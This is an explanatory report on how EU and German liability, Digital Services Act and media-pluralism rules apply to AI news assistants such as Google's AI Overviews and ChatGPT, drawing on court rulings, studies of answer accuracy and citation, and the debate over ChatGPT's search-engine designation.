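# How platform, defamation and media-pluralism law applies to AI assistants that summarize news

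## How does an AI assistant turn news into an answer, and why does its legal label matter?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or search feature that answers questions in generated text. ChatGPT and Perplexity are chatbots. Google shows a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary search results, and offers a separate AI Mode for longer exchanges. Many of the questions people ask these assistants are about the news, such as who won a vote or what a court decided. The assistants compose their answers largely from articles published by newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies.

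The law on published falsehoods developed around two categories, publishers and intermediaries. A publisher is responsible for what it prints. An intermediary, such as a web host or a social network, carries what other people say and usually isn't held responsible for it until someone reports a problem. The law has treated search engines much like intermediaries because a list of links mostly points to statements that others have made. An AI assistant also points to other people's articles, but it makes statements of its own, so it partly fits both categories. Courts and regulators have not all chosen the same one.

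### A false answer about a councillor

An invented case helps distinguish the different laws. A local newspaper reports that a court has cleared a town councillor of fraud. Another outlet reports that a court has convicted a building contractor of fraud. Both articles are accurate, and the two people share a surname. A resident asks an assistant how the councillor's case ended. The assistant links to both articles and answers that the court convicted the councillor, a statement that appears in neither article.

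Two publishing companies in Munich made a very similar complaint in early 2026, after Google's AI Overviews associated them with scams and subscription traps. They told a regional court, LG München I (2026), that the summaries had mixed in information about unrelated firms. The court granted most of the injunction they wanted. By then Google's system was generating a different text for the same kind of search, with a warning not to confuse the name with that of a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

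### From question to answer

Google has published a fair amount about how its system works, so it serves as the main illustration. Other assistants differ in the details.

The provider's system first determines whether to generate an answer at all. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing an overview: it should add something to the ordinary results, and the system should have high confidence in its quality. An overview may not appear for current events, where accuracy to the minute matters. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest. By topic, it was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government. So a resident who types the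 councillor's name and "fraud" will probably see plain links, while one who asks a full question is much more likely to get a generated answer. By setting the thresholds, which it does not publish, Google decides which news topics get a machine-written summary.

In its guide for website owners, Google describes a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Its ranking systems fetch relevant, recent pages from the search index, and the model builds its response from the information in them. The model also generates extra searches related to the original one, which Google calls "query fan-out". For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to a search for the best herbicides. In the same way, a question about the councillor might lead to a search for the surname plus "convicted", which could easily bring in Article 2 even though the resident never typed that word.

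The provider limits which pages the system can use. A page is eligible only if it is in Google's index, can appear with a short extract, and belongs to a site included in the generative features. If the newspaper behind Article 1 has kept its site out, the system uses the other eligible pages. Retrieval can also go wrong, for example by finding last year's report of the charges but missing last week's report of the acquittal.

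**Selection of passages.** The system then chooses which passages to use from the retrieved pages, a separate choice from the ranking that users see. The median overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited eight pages, and nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Selection matters for accuracy because news writing relies on context. "The defendant received a two-year sentence" is clear halfway down Article 2 because the headline has already named the contractor. Without the headline, and next to a passage about the councillor, it could refer to either of them.

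In the **generation** step, a language model takes the question and the passages and produces new text piece by piece, following patterns it learned in training. If the two people in the example are merged into one, it most likely happens here. The provider chooses the model, how to train it and how confident its answers sound. For AI Mode, Google says it uses training that rewards statements likely to be accurate and backed by the inputs. That should reduce the risk, but Google also concedes that the system may misinterpret web content or miss context. On its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells users that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

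Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in the overviews they checked, and that the failure rate had almost no relation to the sources' credibility. Using two careful newspapers as sources therefore does little to protect the councillor.

Finally, the provider decides how many links to show and where. According to LG München I, sections of the overview it had to judge carried a link symbol, which opened a box of search results that might serve as references or as further reading. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reports that in May 2026 Google announced more links close to the text they support. A link beside a sentence looks like a footnote, but it does not prove that the sentence came from that page, because in AI Mode the model can find further supporting pages while it is still generating the response.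 In the councillor's case, both links are genuine and relevant, and Article 1 contains the truth, but a reader who takes the links as proof without opening them will not learn it.

### The same question without a generated answer, or without a search

An ordinary results page would have shown the resident two headlines, each with a short extract in the newspaper's own words. Google would still have chosen the order and the extracts, and a hasty reader might still have mixed up the two people. But the word "convicted" would have appeared in a headline about a contractor, and the false sentence about the councillor would not have existed. Lewandowski (2025), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt*, a study for Germany's state media authorities, describes such generated text as new "information objects". Search systems used to link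 to documents, and now they also write documents and display them on the results page.

When Lewandowski gathered data in May 2025, Google and Bing placed generated answers among their other results, while Perplexity and ChatGPT showed only the generated answer. Google does not let users switch overviews off, but its "Web" filter brings back a page of text links.

A chatbot can also answer from memory, meaning patterns stored in the model during training, without searching. It then can't confuse retrieved passages, but readers have no retrieved articles to check the answer against or trace an error to. It also can't report a verdict that came after its training data. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion that two law professors wrote for the same media authorities, concludes that a system without web access, like the original ChatGPT, cannot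 be a search engine under EU law. Today the same chatbot may search for one question and rely on memory for the next.

### What each label brings

Three labels are on offer:

- A **publisher or content provider** makes statements that the law treats as its own content.
- An **intermediary service** transmits, caches or hosts information that its users supply.
- An **online search engine** lets people search, in principle, all websites. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation of 2022 on online services, defines it as a kind of intermediary.

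The table follows EU and German law, mainly as Oster and Busch describe it. The State Media Treaty is the agreement among the German states on broadcasting and online media.

| | Publisher or content provider | Intermediary | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability for a falsehood** | Liable under general law, as for any statement of its own | Exempt for users' information if it meets the conditions in Articles 4 to 6 DSA | Lawyers dispute how the exemptions apply; German courts do not treat ordinary results as the engine's own statements |
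| **Duties before notice** | Obey general law; meet journalistic standards only if the service counts as journalism | No general duty to monitor | No general duty to check results; a very large engine must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| **Duties after notice** | Stop the unlawful statement; liability does not depend on notice | A host must act quickly against illegal content once it knows of it | Check the reported violation and act on it |
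| **Pluralism duties** | Outside the State Media Treaty's rules for media intermediaries | If it presents journalism: disclose how it selects and ranks, and do not discriminate against journalistic offerings | Usually the same German duties; for a very large engine, harm to media pluralism is also a systemic risk |
| **Privileges** | Source protection and data-protection exceptions, but only for journalism | The liability exemption | The exemption, so far as it reaches search engines |

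The publisher label is best for the councillor because the provider is responsible for the sentence as its own, and the councillor need not show that anyone at the company knew about it. Under the intermediary label, the councillor would normally have to report the falsehood first, and the provider could be liable only if it then failed to act.

"Publisher" is not always the strictest label. If the assistant had instead given the wrong closing time for the polling stations, nobody's reputation would suffer, and the councillor's route through defamation law would be useless. Oster and Busch point out that a false statement is unlawful only in exceptional cases, such as defamation or damage to a business's credit. A content provider that misinforms voters might therefore owe them very little, whereas a very large search engine must assess its effects on elections before anyone complains. Oster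 and Busch think this is the wrong way round for machine-generated text. They want lawmakers to give AI search services duties of care similar to those that already bind media intermediaries.

They also doubt that an assistant could claim the benefits that come with journalism. German and EU rules on AI-assisted journalism assume that a human reviews the text or takes editorial control of it, and nobody at Google reads an overview before the user does. On this view, the provider would be responsible for its words as a publisher is, but would resemble a publisher in few other ways. It would have neither a journalist's right to protect sources nor a journalist's professional duties.

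### Several labels at once

A service can have different legal labels under different laws. In August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law* reported that, a month earlier, German regulators had said national media law covers AI Overviews and Perplexity. The regulators classed both services as content providers, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. LG München I treated the overview as Google's own content under German civil law. These decisions can coexist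 to some extent because each applied a different statute with its own definitions. They are harder to reconcile where the Digital Services Act classes search engines as intermediaries, because an intermediary is supposed to pass on what others have supplied.

A legal label may cover only part of a service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA duties attach to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users but is only part of what people use the chatbot for. If the resident's question didn't trigger a search, it is at least unclear whether those duties cover the answer.

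Different parts of a single results page can have different legal status. Oster and Busch treat the answer text as the provider's own content, unless it is a quotation that users can clearly recognise as one. The articles behind the links remain other people's content. How Oster and Busch classify the choice of links depends on what the links are for. If the links offer further reading, which they think is the usual case, the provider acts as an intermediary in choosing them and must not discriminate against journalistic offerings. If a link serves as evidence for a specific statement, it becomes part of the provider's own content, much like a citation in an essay.

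In the councillor's case, then, links to Articles 1 and 2 would probably count as mediation if they appeared in a box under the answer, but would be part of the false statement if they were attached to the word "convicted". When Google moves links closer to the sentences they support, readers can check the answer more easily, but under this test the links are less likely to be covered by the rules that protect news outlets against discriminatory selection.

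### Which law is European and which is national

The DSA is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national parliaments having to enact it. Its definitions of intermediary and search engine are the same in every country, and the EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what they mean.

Defamation is a matter of national law, and the EU has no definition of it. Rome II, the EU regulation that normally decides which country's law governs a civil wrong, excludes violations of personality rights. LG München I therefore used Germany's own conflict rule, which led it to German law. EU law still decided where the companies could sue. It lets a person harmed by an online publication sue in the member state where the centre of their interests lies, which for the councillor is presumably their home state.

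The Munich court also considered two other EU laws but relied on neither. Beyond existing remedies, the AI Act offered at most a complaint to a supervisory authority. The General Data Protection Regulation protects only natural persons, and the claimants were companies. The councillor in the invented case is a natural person and might be able to rely on it, which makes that case slightly stronger than the companies'.

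Both the EU and Germany have rules on media pluralism, meaning the public's access to many independent sources of news and opinion. The EU's rules include the DSA, which requires very large search engines to examine their effects on pluralism, and the European Media Freedom Act. Germany's State Media Treaty imposes duties of transparency and non-discrimination, which state media authorities enforce. Most of those duties don't apply to services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany. Oster and Busch expect disputes over jurisdiction if the Commission supervises an assistant as a search engine while state authorities supervise it as a content provider.

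The councillor's lawsuit also involves both national and EU law. A national court decides whether the sentence is defamatory, but the assistant's label under the DSA can determine whether the councillor can win damages from the provider. If a DSA exemption covers the assistant, the court cannot award damages against the provider, though it can still order the provider to end the infringement.

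## How often do news answers misstate the facts or hide the sources?

The councillor can sue over a single false sentence, but a regulator acting against a whole service has to know how often such sentences appear. A publisher complaining of lost readers has to show that generated answers keep people from visiting its site. Journalists, academics and fact-checkers have been measuring both the errors and the loss of readers. Their headline error rates range from under 5% to 45%, largely because they count different things as errors.

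### The public broadcasters' study

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers. According to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part, the graders did not know which assistant had written which answer.

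At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the average. 76% of its answers had a significant problem, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

The journalists counted it as a sourcing fault if an answer gave no source or linked to a page that didn't contain the claim. If an assistant had correctly told the resident that the court cleared the councillor but given no link, the journalists could have marked the answer down, but the councillor would have had no grounds to sue. The 20% figure for accuracy is closer to what a court would consider, but it still includes outdated figures that damage nobody's reputation. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant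 problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Two features of the design may have raised the numbers. The testers asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have prompted some false attributions. The graders also worked for organisations with an interest in the result, since the same report includes a recommendation that regulators consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content. The graders couldn't see the assistants' names, which prevented them from favouring one assistant over another but not from being strict with all four.

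A Swiss test from the same summer suggests how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. For the University of Zurich study *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Perplexity specific questions about current events in July 2025. They checked only whether each answer was correct, not whether it matched the cited page. ChatGPT answered 93.3% of the questions correctly and Perplexity 91.5%. A few weeks earlier, the broadcasters had found significant problems in 36% of ChatGPT's answers.

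The BBC had run a similar test before, and in its own results the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Across the whole 2025 study, the assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round, so they were also answering questions they might earlier have declined.

### Newer models and same-day news

Those grades are for the assistants of mid-2025. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, five of them newer than those assistants, from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they turned stories from six regional BBC services, in six languages, into multiple-choice questions with five options. They asked 2,100 questions in all, typically within a day of the story's publication.

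| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (older, smaller) | 69.0% | 86.2% |

The chatbots that linked most often were not reliably the most accurate. GPT-5 included a link in almost every answer but got about one question in seven wrong.

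These scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without the options, and even the two chatbots with the smallest declines dropped by 11 and 13 percentage points. The resident in the councillor's case offers no options, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. However, the makers have since released newer models.

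More than 70% of the errors arose because the system found no useful page, or found one on the same topic with different details. In 67 cases, or about one answer in 190, the chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, as happened to the councillor. The estimate is rough because three language models sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

Chatbots are also less accurate when the question itself contains an error. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtly false detail to their questions, the stronger chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the worst-performing chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. If a councillor was never convicted, a resident who asked "What sentence did the councillor get?" would therefore run a much higher risk of a false answer than one who asked how the case ended.

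By contrast, chatbots mostly debunked false foreign propaganda in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The 30 questions were built on false claims, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo reported that the chatbots did better than search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. The most likely explanation is that well-known propaganda attracts published rebuttals, which a search can find, while a misremembered detail from a local fraud trial does not.

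### Google's overviews

The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, tested Google's AI Overviews with a standard set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes". The study did not compare the overviews with ordinary search results, and its questions were not specifically about news.

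Xu and colleagues tested overviews on trending topics and found that 11.0% of claims lacked support in the cited pages. For 7.0% of all claims, the researchers' software found nothing on the point in the text it had collected, though some of those claims may be true or may rest on text behind a paywall. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. Only 2.7% contradicted a cited page outright, as when an overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon while the sources described a flyby. The false sentence about the councillor would belong in this last group, because Article 1 reports the acquittal. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so there is roughly one contradicted claim for every three overviews.

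Even an accurate error rate doesn't help a claimant prove what one user saw on a particular day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. Some did present outdated facts as current or give a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to the next. A claimant would therefore do well to save a copy of the answer.

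### Which news outlets do the answers cite?

Of the 5,313 links that Vogler and colleagues collected, 73.2% of ChatGPT's and 66.5% of Perplexity's led to journalism. On questions about Switzerland, Swiss media received 36.7% of ChatGPT's links and 47.1% of Perplexity's. On questions that mentioned no country, their share fell below 5%, even though the researchers asked in German and French from Swiss internet addresses.

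Two highly rated Swiss newspapers, the NZZ and Le Temps, received three links between them, partly because both block the chatbots' crawlers. Blocking doesn't always work, though. The Aargauer Zeitung also blocked the crawlers and was still among the most cited Swiss titles, probably because chatbots pick up headlines and extracts from search engines.

Suzgun and colleagues drew all their questions from BBC stories, yet GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers and Claude never did, while Grok cited it in 28.5%. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so companies that respect those restrictions will tend to cite it less. Readers then get facts that the BBC also reported, with a link to another source.

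The broadest measurement so far is from October 2026. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares the concentration of visits to news sites with the concentration of citations by AI systems in each country. It uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share, so ten outlets with 10% each give 1,000 and a single outlet with everything gives 10,000. Citations were more concentrated than visits for all five systems in the main dataset. In the median country, the ratio of the citation index to the visit index ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini, with AI Overviews at 1.57.

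Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. The main dataset also leans towards English-language questions from the United States. Carragher used a second dataset to look at questions in the users' own languages in 16 countries. In that dataset, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic, mainly because of Russia and China. The concern about political balance therefore applies mainly to answers in those two countries' languages.

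Xu and colleagues found seemingly the opposite. The ten most cited sites received 29.7% of the links in AI Overviews, but 54.5% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. However, they compared overviews with other search results, including social networks and video sites, whereas Carragher compared them with the news outlets people actually visit. An overview could easily draw on more sites than the results page below it and on fewer news outlets than the public reads, so the claim that overviews reduce diversity is unclear unless it specifies the comparison.

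They should also say which product they mean. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap among the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, even though Google runs all three.

### News use and clicks

The EBU and BBC cite a 2025 survey of 48 countries in which only 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, said they used AI assistants for news every week. Such figures count people who turn to a chatbot, but they can miss people who come across an AI Overview above their Google search results. Google says more than 2 billion people use these overviews.

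In BBC research that accompanied the broadcasters' study, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news outlet less if an AI summary contained mistakes. The newspaper that correctly reported the councillor's acquittal could therefore lose some credibility because of an assistant's mistake.

Publishers' larger complaint is about traffic. *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence*, Negreiro's December 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, reports that publishers' associations claimed traffic losses of up to 25% from AI Overviews, and a digital marketing company claimed up to 50%. Such before-and-after figures can't isolate the cause. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google only made overviews a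 standard feature in the United States in May 2024. The same article reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website, though that includes searches that would never have led to a click.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how the overviews affect clicks. They recruited 1,065 US users in January 2026 to use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group and removed the overviews for another, closing the gap on the page so that users wouldn't notice. A third group used AI Mode. On searches that triggered an overview, users clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they saw it and 0.61 when they didn't, a reduction of 38%. The first two groups behaved alike on other searches, which is strong evidence that the overview caused the difference.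 The trade site PPC Land reports that a June revision put the reduction at 39.8%.

Google disputes that overviews harm publishers. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), Google's position is that overviews make searching easier, which can lead to more searches, and that their links send people to helpful pages. Google has also argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives little support to these claims. The researchers found no change in the number of searches, how long people stayed on the sites they visited, or how quickly they left. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, and users who lost the overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

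Still, the experiment covered two weeks of desktop browsing and every kind of search. The loss for news sites could be smaller, because Xu and colleagues seldom saw overviews on political topics.

Lost clicks would reduce media pluralism only if outlets lost enough income to shrink or close and other sources failed to replace them. EU law requires the largest search engines to assess this risk. Carragher modelled an extreme case in which all search traffic passes through AI Overviews and readers visit news sites in proportion to their citations. Ownership concentration in US news would then rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. But readers rarely follow the citations, and Carragher presents the AI results as hypotheses for longer studies to test. Google has records that would show how many readers each news site has lost. Outside researchers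 have so far used browser extensions, crawlers and commercial estimates, and their access to Google's own data depends on the Digital Services Act.

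## Is an AI assistant a search engine under the Digital Services Act?

Under the DSA, outside researchers can demand internal data only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or very large search engines. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, having decided on 31 August 2026 that it met the definition of a search engine in Article 3(j). EU lawmakers adopted that definition in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

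Writers on both sides of the dispute mostly accept that an assistant with web search functions as a search engine. They disagree about whether an assistant that writes its own answers can be an "intermediary service", which the definition of a search engine also requires.

### The elements of the definition

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language, by entering a query on any subject as a keyword, phrase, voice request or other input. The service must also return results, which can be "in any format" in which users can find information related to their request.

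| Element | Assistant that searches the web | Assistant that answers from memory | AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query on any subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search of, in principle, all websites | Yes | No, on the usual reading | Yes, through Google's index |
| Results in any format | Probably | Doubtful, since it has searched nothing | Yes, as part of the results page |
| Intermediary service | Disputed | Disputed, and harder to defend | Accepted for Google Search, disputed for the generated text |

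Neither AI assistants nor Google search every website. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. They read "in principle" in the definition as allowing for paywalls and for sites that block crawlers. On their reading, ChatGPT's search qualifies even though publishers can opt out of it. A newspaper's own chatbot that searches only the newspaper's archive would not be a search engine.

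An assistant that answers from memory is harder to classify. Oster and Busch do not count it as a search engine because it has no access to the web. Lorente and Gardhouse would. They argue that training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, and that the model then finds facts there much as a search engine does in an index. They cite research in which models retrieved many facts through simple operations on their internal representations.

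That research is good evidence that models store facts, but Article 3(j) is about searching websites, and the model doesn't search any when the resident asks about the councillor. Lorente and Gardhouse also concede that nobody can trace knowledge stored this way to specific sources. On their reading, a digital encyclopedia compiled from websites would come close to being a search engine too.

The definition's words "in any format" give the strongest support for treating an assistant as a search engine. Oster and Busch conclude that the results can take the form of a chatbot's reply instead of a ranked list of links. Lawmakers supported this reading in Recital 119 of the 2024 AI Act, which Lorente and Gardhouse quote. The recital calls for a technology-neutral interpretation of the DSA and gives the example of a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing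 knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". An assistant with retrieval works almost exactly this way. However, a recital only helps to interpret a law, and this one belongs to the AI Act rather than the DSA. It also covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" the chatbot searches.

Legal scholar Joan Barata thinks that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Barata distinguished tools that purely assist a search from tools that deliver elaborated answers, even when those answers came from a search. The distinction may make sense as policy, but it is hard to reconcile with Recital 119.

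AI Overviews are the easiest case, because the Commission had designated Google Search before Google introduced them. Oster and Busch see no reason for Google Search's status to change. AI Overviews and AI Mode both rely on Google's ordinary crawling, indexing and ranking, and give users links to other websites.

### An intermediary without a category

Article 3(g) defines three kinds of intermediary service: "mere conduit" services, such as VPNs; caching services, which keep temporary copies to speed up delivery; and hosting services, such as web hosts. In each case, a user of the service supplies the information.

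Even a conventional search engine fits this list badly. Google's crawler fetched the article reporting the councillor's acquittal; the newspaper did not upload it to Google.

The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service but omits it from the list of intermediary services. This mismatch arose during drafting. According to Oster and Busch, the Commission's original proposal left search engines out, and negotiators added the definition only in the trilogue, the final talks between the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had wanted to list search engines as a separate kind of intermediary and give them the liability exemption for caching, but Lorente and Gardhouse note that this proposal failed.

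In a 2023 article, *Is it a platform? Is it a search engine? It's Chat GPT!*, Botero Arcila wrote that search engines "don't fit squarely in the definition of any of the intermediaries" (quoted in Lorente and Gardhouse). Scholars have since read the two provisions together in three ways.

Oster and Busch treat search engines as a fourth category of intermediary service. Article 3(g) looks like a complete list, but Recital 5 says the DSA applies "in particular" to the three listed kinds, which leaves room for others. They also think search engines do too many different things to count as conduits, caches or hosts. This reading deals with the gap in the list, but it doesn't explain how a service can be an intermediary for text it wrote itself.

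Lorente and Gardhouse classify search engines as hosting services. They argue that search engines store users' queries to improve and personalise results, and that users implicitly ask for this storage when they search. Because the Council's proposal failed, they infer that search engines had to fit an existing category. Botero Arcila had also found hosting the most likely fit. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi take a similar view in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), pointing to the feedback that chatbots store to personalise their answers.

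Oster and Busch regard hosting as the next-best classification. The DSA's rules for very large search engines seem to be written as if some duties of online platforms, which are hosting services, also applied to these search engines. Oster and Busch warn, though, that this could be one of several drafting slips caused by the late insertion of search engines into the Act.

The hosting reading is problematic because the stored information is the user's question. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other large generative AI models* (2023) that the model, not the user, produces the text, so the definition of hosting cannot cover it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the output and base their case on the prompts and on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and can share. In the councillor's case, OpenAI would be hosting the resident's question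 but not the false sentence. That might bring the service under the DSA, but through a part of the service that has little to do with errors in the news.

According to Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, the Commission identified both Google Search and Microsoft's Bing as intermediary services when it designated them. The German commentator Hofmann, however, holds that search engines are not intermediary services, a view that Oster and Busch report and reject. Hofmann's view fits the closed list in Article 3(g), but it contradicts the plain words of Article 3(j). It would also leave rules for search engines in a regulation that applies only to intermediary services.

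### Can an intermediary write the answer?

Oster and Busch completed their opinion in June 2026, while the Commission was still considering ChatGPT. Their objection is based on their view that a generated answer is the provider's own content. If they are right, the DSA does not cover the answer, because it governs only intermediary services, and a company could challenge a designation in court.

They think a search engine must involve information supplied by users, even though Article 3(j), unlike Article 3(g), does not expressly mention it. Their reasons are that all three listed services require such information and that the word "intermediary" already implies other people's content. On this reading, the sentence about the councillor's conviction does not qualify, because no user or website supplied it.

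This argument is strong for the individual sentences an assistant generates but weaker for the service as a whole. An assistant that searches the web also finds other people's articles and links to them. Oster and Busch themselves treat that as mediation, which is why they consider the search-engine label apt for the search functions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. A service could therefore be a search engine even if it displays some text of its own. How the label affects liability for that text is a separate question.

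Those who would count AI assistants as search engines rely heavily on the DSA's purpose. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access, that this access would let users search, in principle, all websites. In their 2026 article, they regard the designation as confirming that the DSA is technology-neutral, or at least able to cover services that did not exist when lawmakers drafted it. Oster and Busch partly agree. They think lawmakers would presumably have included AI search if they had foreseen it, and that leaving it out creates serious gaps.

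Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi go further and call a functional interpretation legally mandatory. Their Verfassungsblog essay cites the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X, which put substance over form. But that decision concerned the meaning of "provider", so it is a weak precedent for the meaning of "search engine". They also use publishers' lost traffic as evidence for classifying assistants as search engines. Lost traffic is a reason to regulate assistants, but designation depends on the legal definition and the number of users.

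The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation, which protects businesses that depend on online services, offers a better answer to the intermediary problem. It defines a search engine in nearly the same words as the DSA. The main difference is that it requires only a "digital service", not an "intermediary service", so under that regulation it seems not to matter whether the provider shows its own content or someone else's.

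The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law on the market power of large technology companies, uses this wider definition. Lawmakers adopted the DMA and the DSA at almost the same time, in autumn 2022, and Oster and Busch think they probably did not want two different concepts of a search engine. In their view, the negotiators wrote "intermediary" into the DSA's definition only because the rest of the DSA covers only intermediaries. Search engines at the time were just intermediaries, so nobody had to think about the difference.

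The Commission already applies the wider definition to chatbots. In July 2026 it decided that chatbots with search functions can get access to Google's search data if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine, as Search Engine Journal reported. But the same term can have different meanings in different EU laws. A court that accepted the argument would have to give the word "intermediary" in Article 3(j) almost no effect, which Oster and Busch admit would go against the structure of the DSA.

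### How ChatGPT came to be designated

Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*, reported that OpenAI declared 11.2 million users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The next figure, published in October 2025, was 120.4 million, above the 45 million needed for designation.

The Commission responded that it was assessing the number. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported the Commission's view at the time that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into another service. That left open whether the DSA would cover a stand-alone chatbot.

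OpenAI declared about 159 million users in late April 2026, and the Commission was still undecided (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source later said that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it could send users to a website on request. The source added that if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is, "the conclusion would have been different".

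The Commission made its decision just under a year after OpenAI first declared a user figure above the threshold. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now lists 185.6 million users for the six months to 30 September 2026.

In its press release, the European Commission reasons in two sentences that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. This covers the queries and the web search but doesn't explain why ChatGPT is an intermediary, which Oster and Busch had called open to challenge. The Commission did give such a reason for Reddit and Roblox, which it designated as platforms on the same day, saying that their users disseminate third-party content to the public.

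The full decision may contain more, but according to The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), the Commission had not yet published it in early September.

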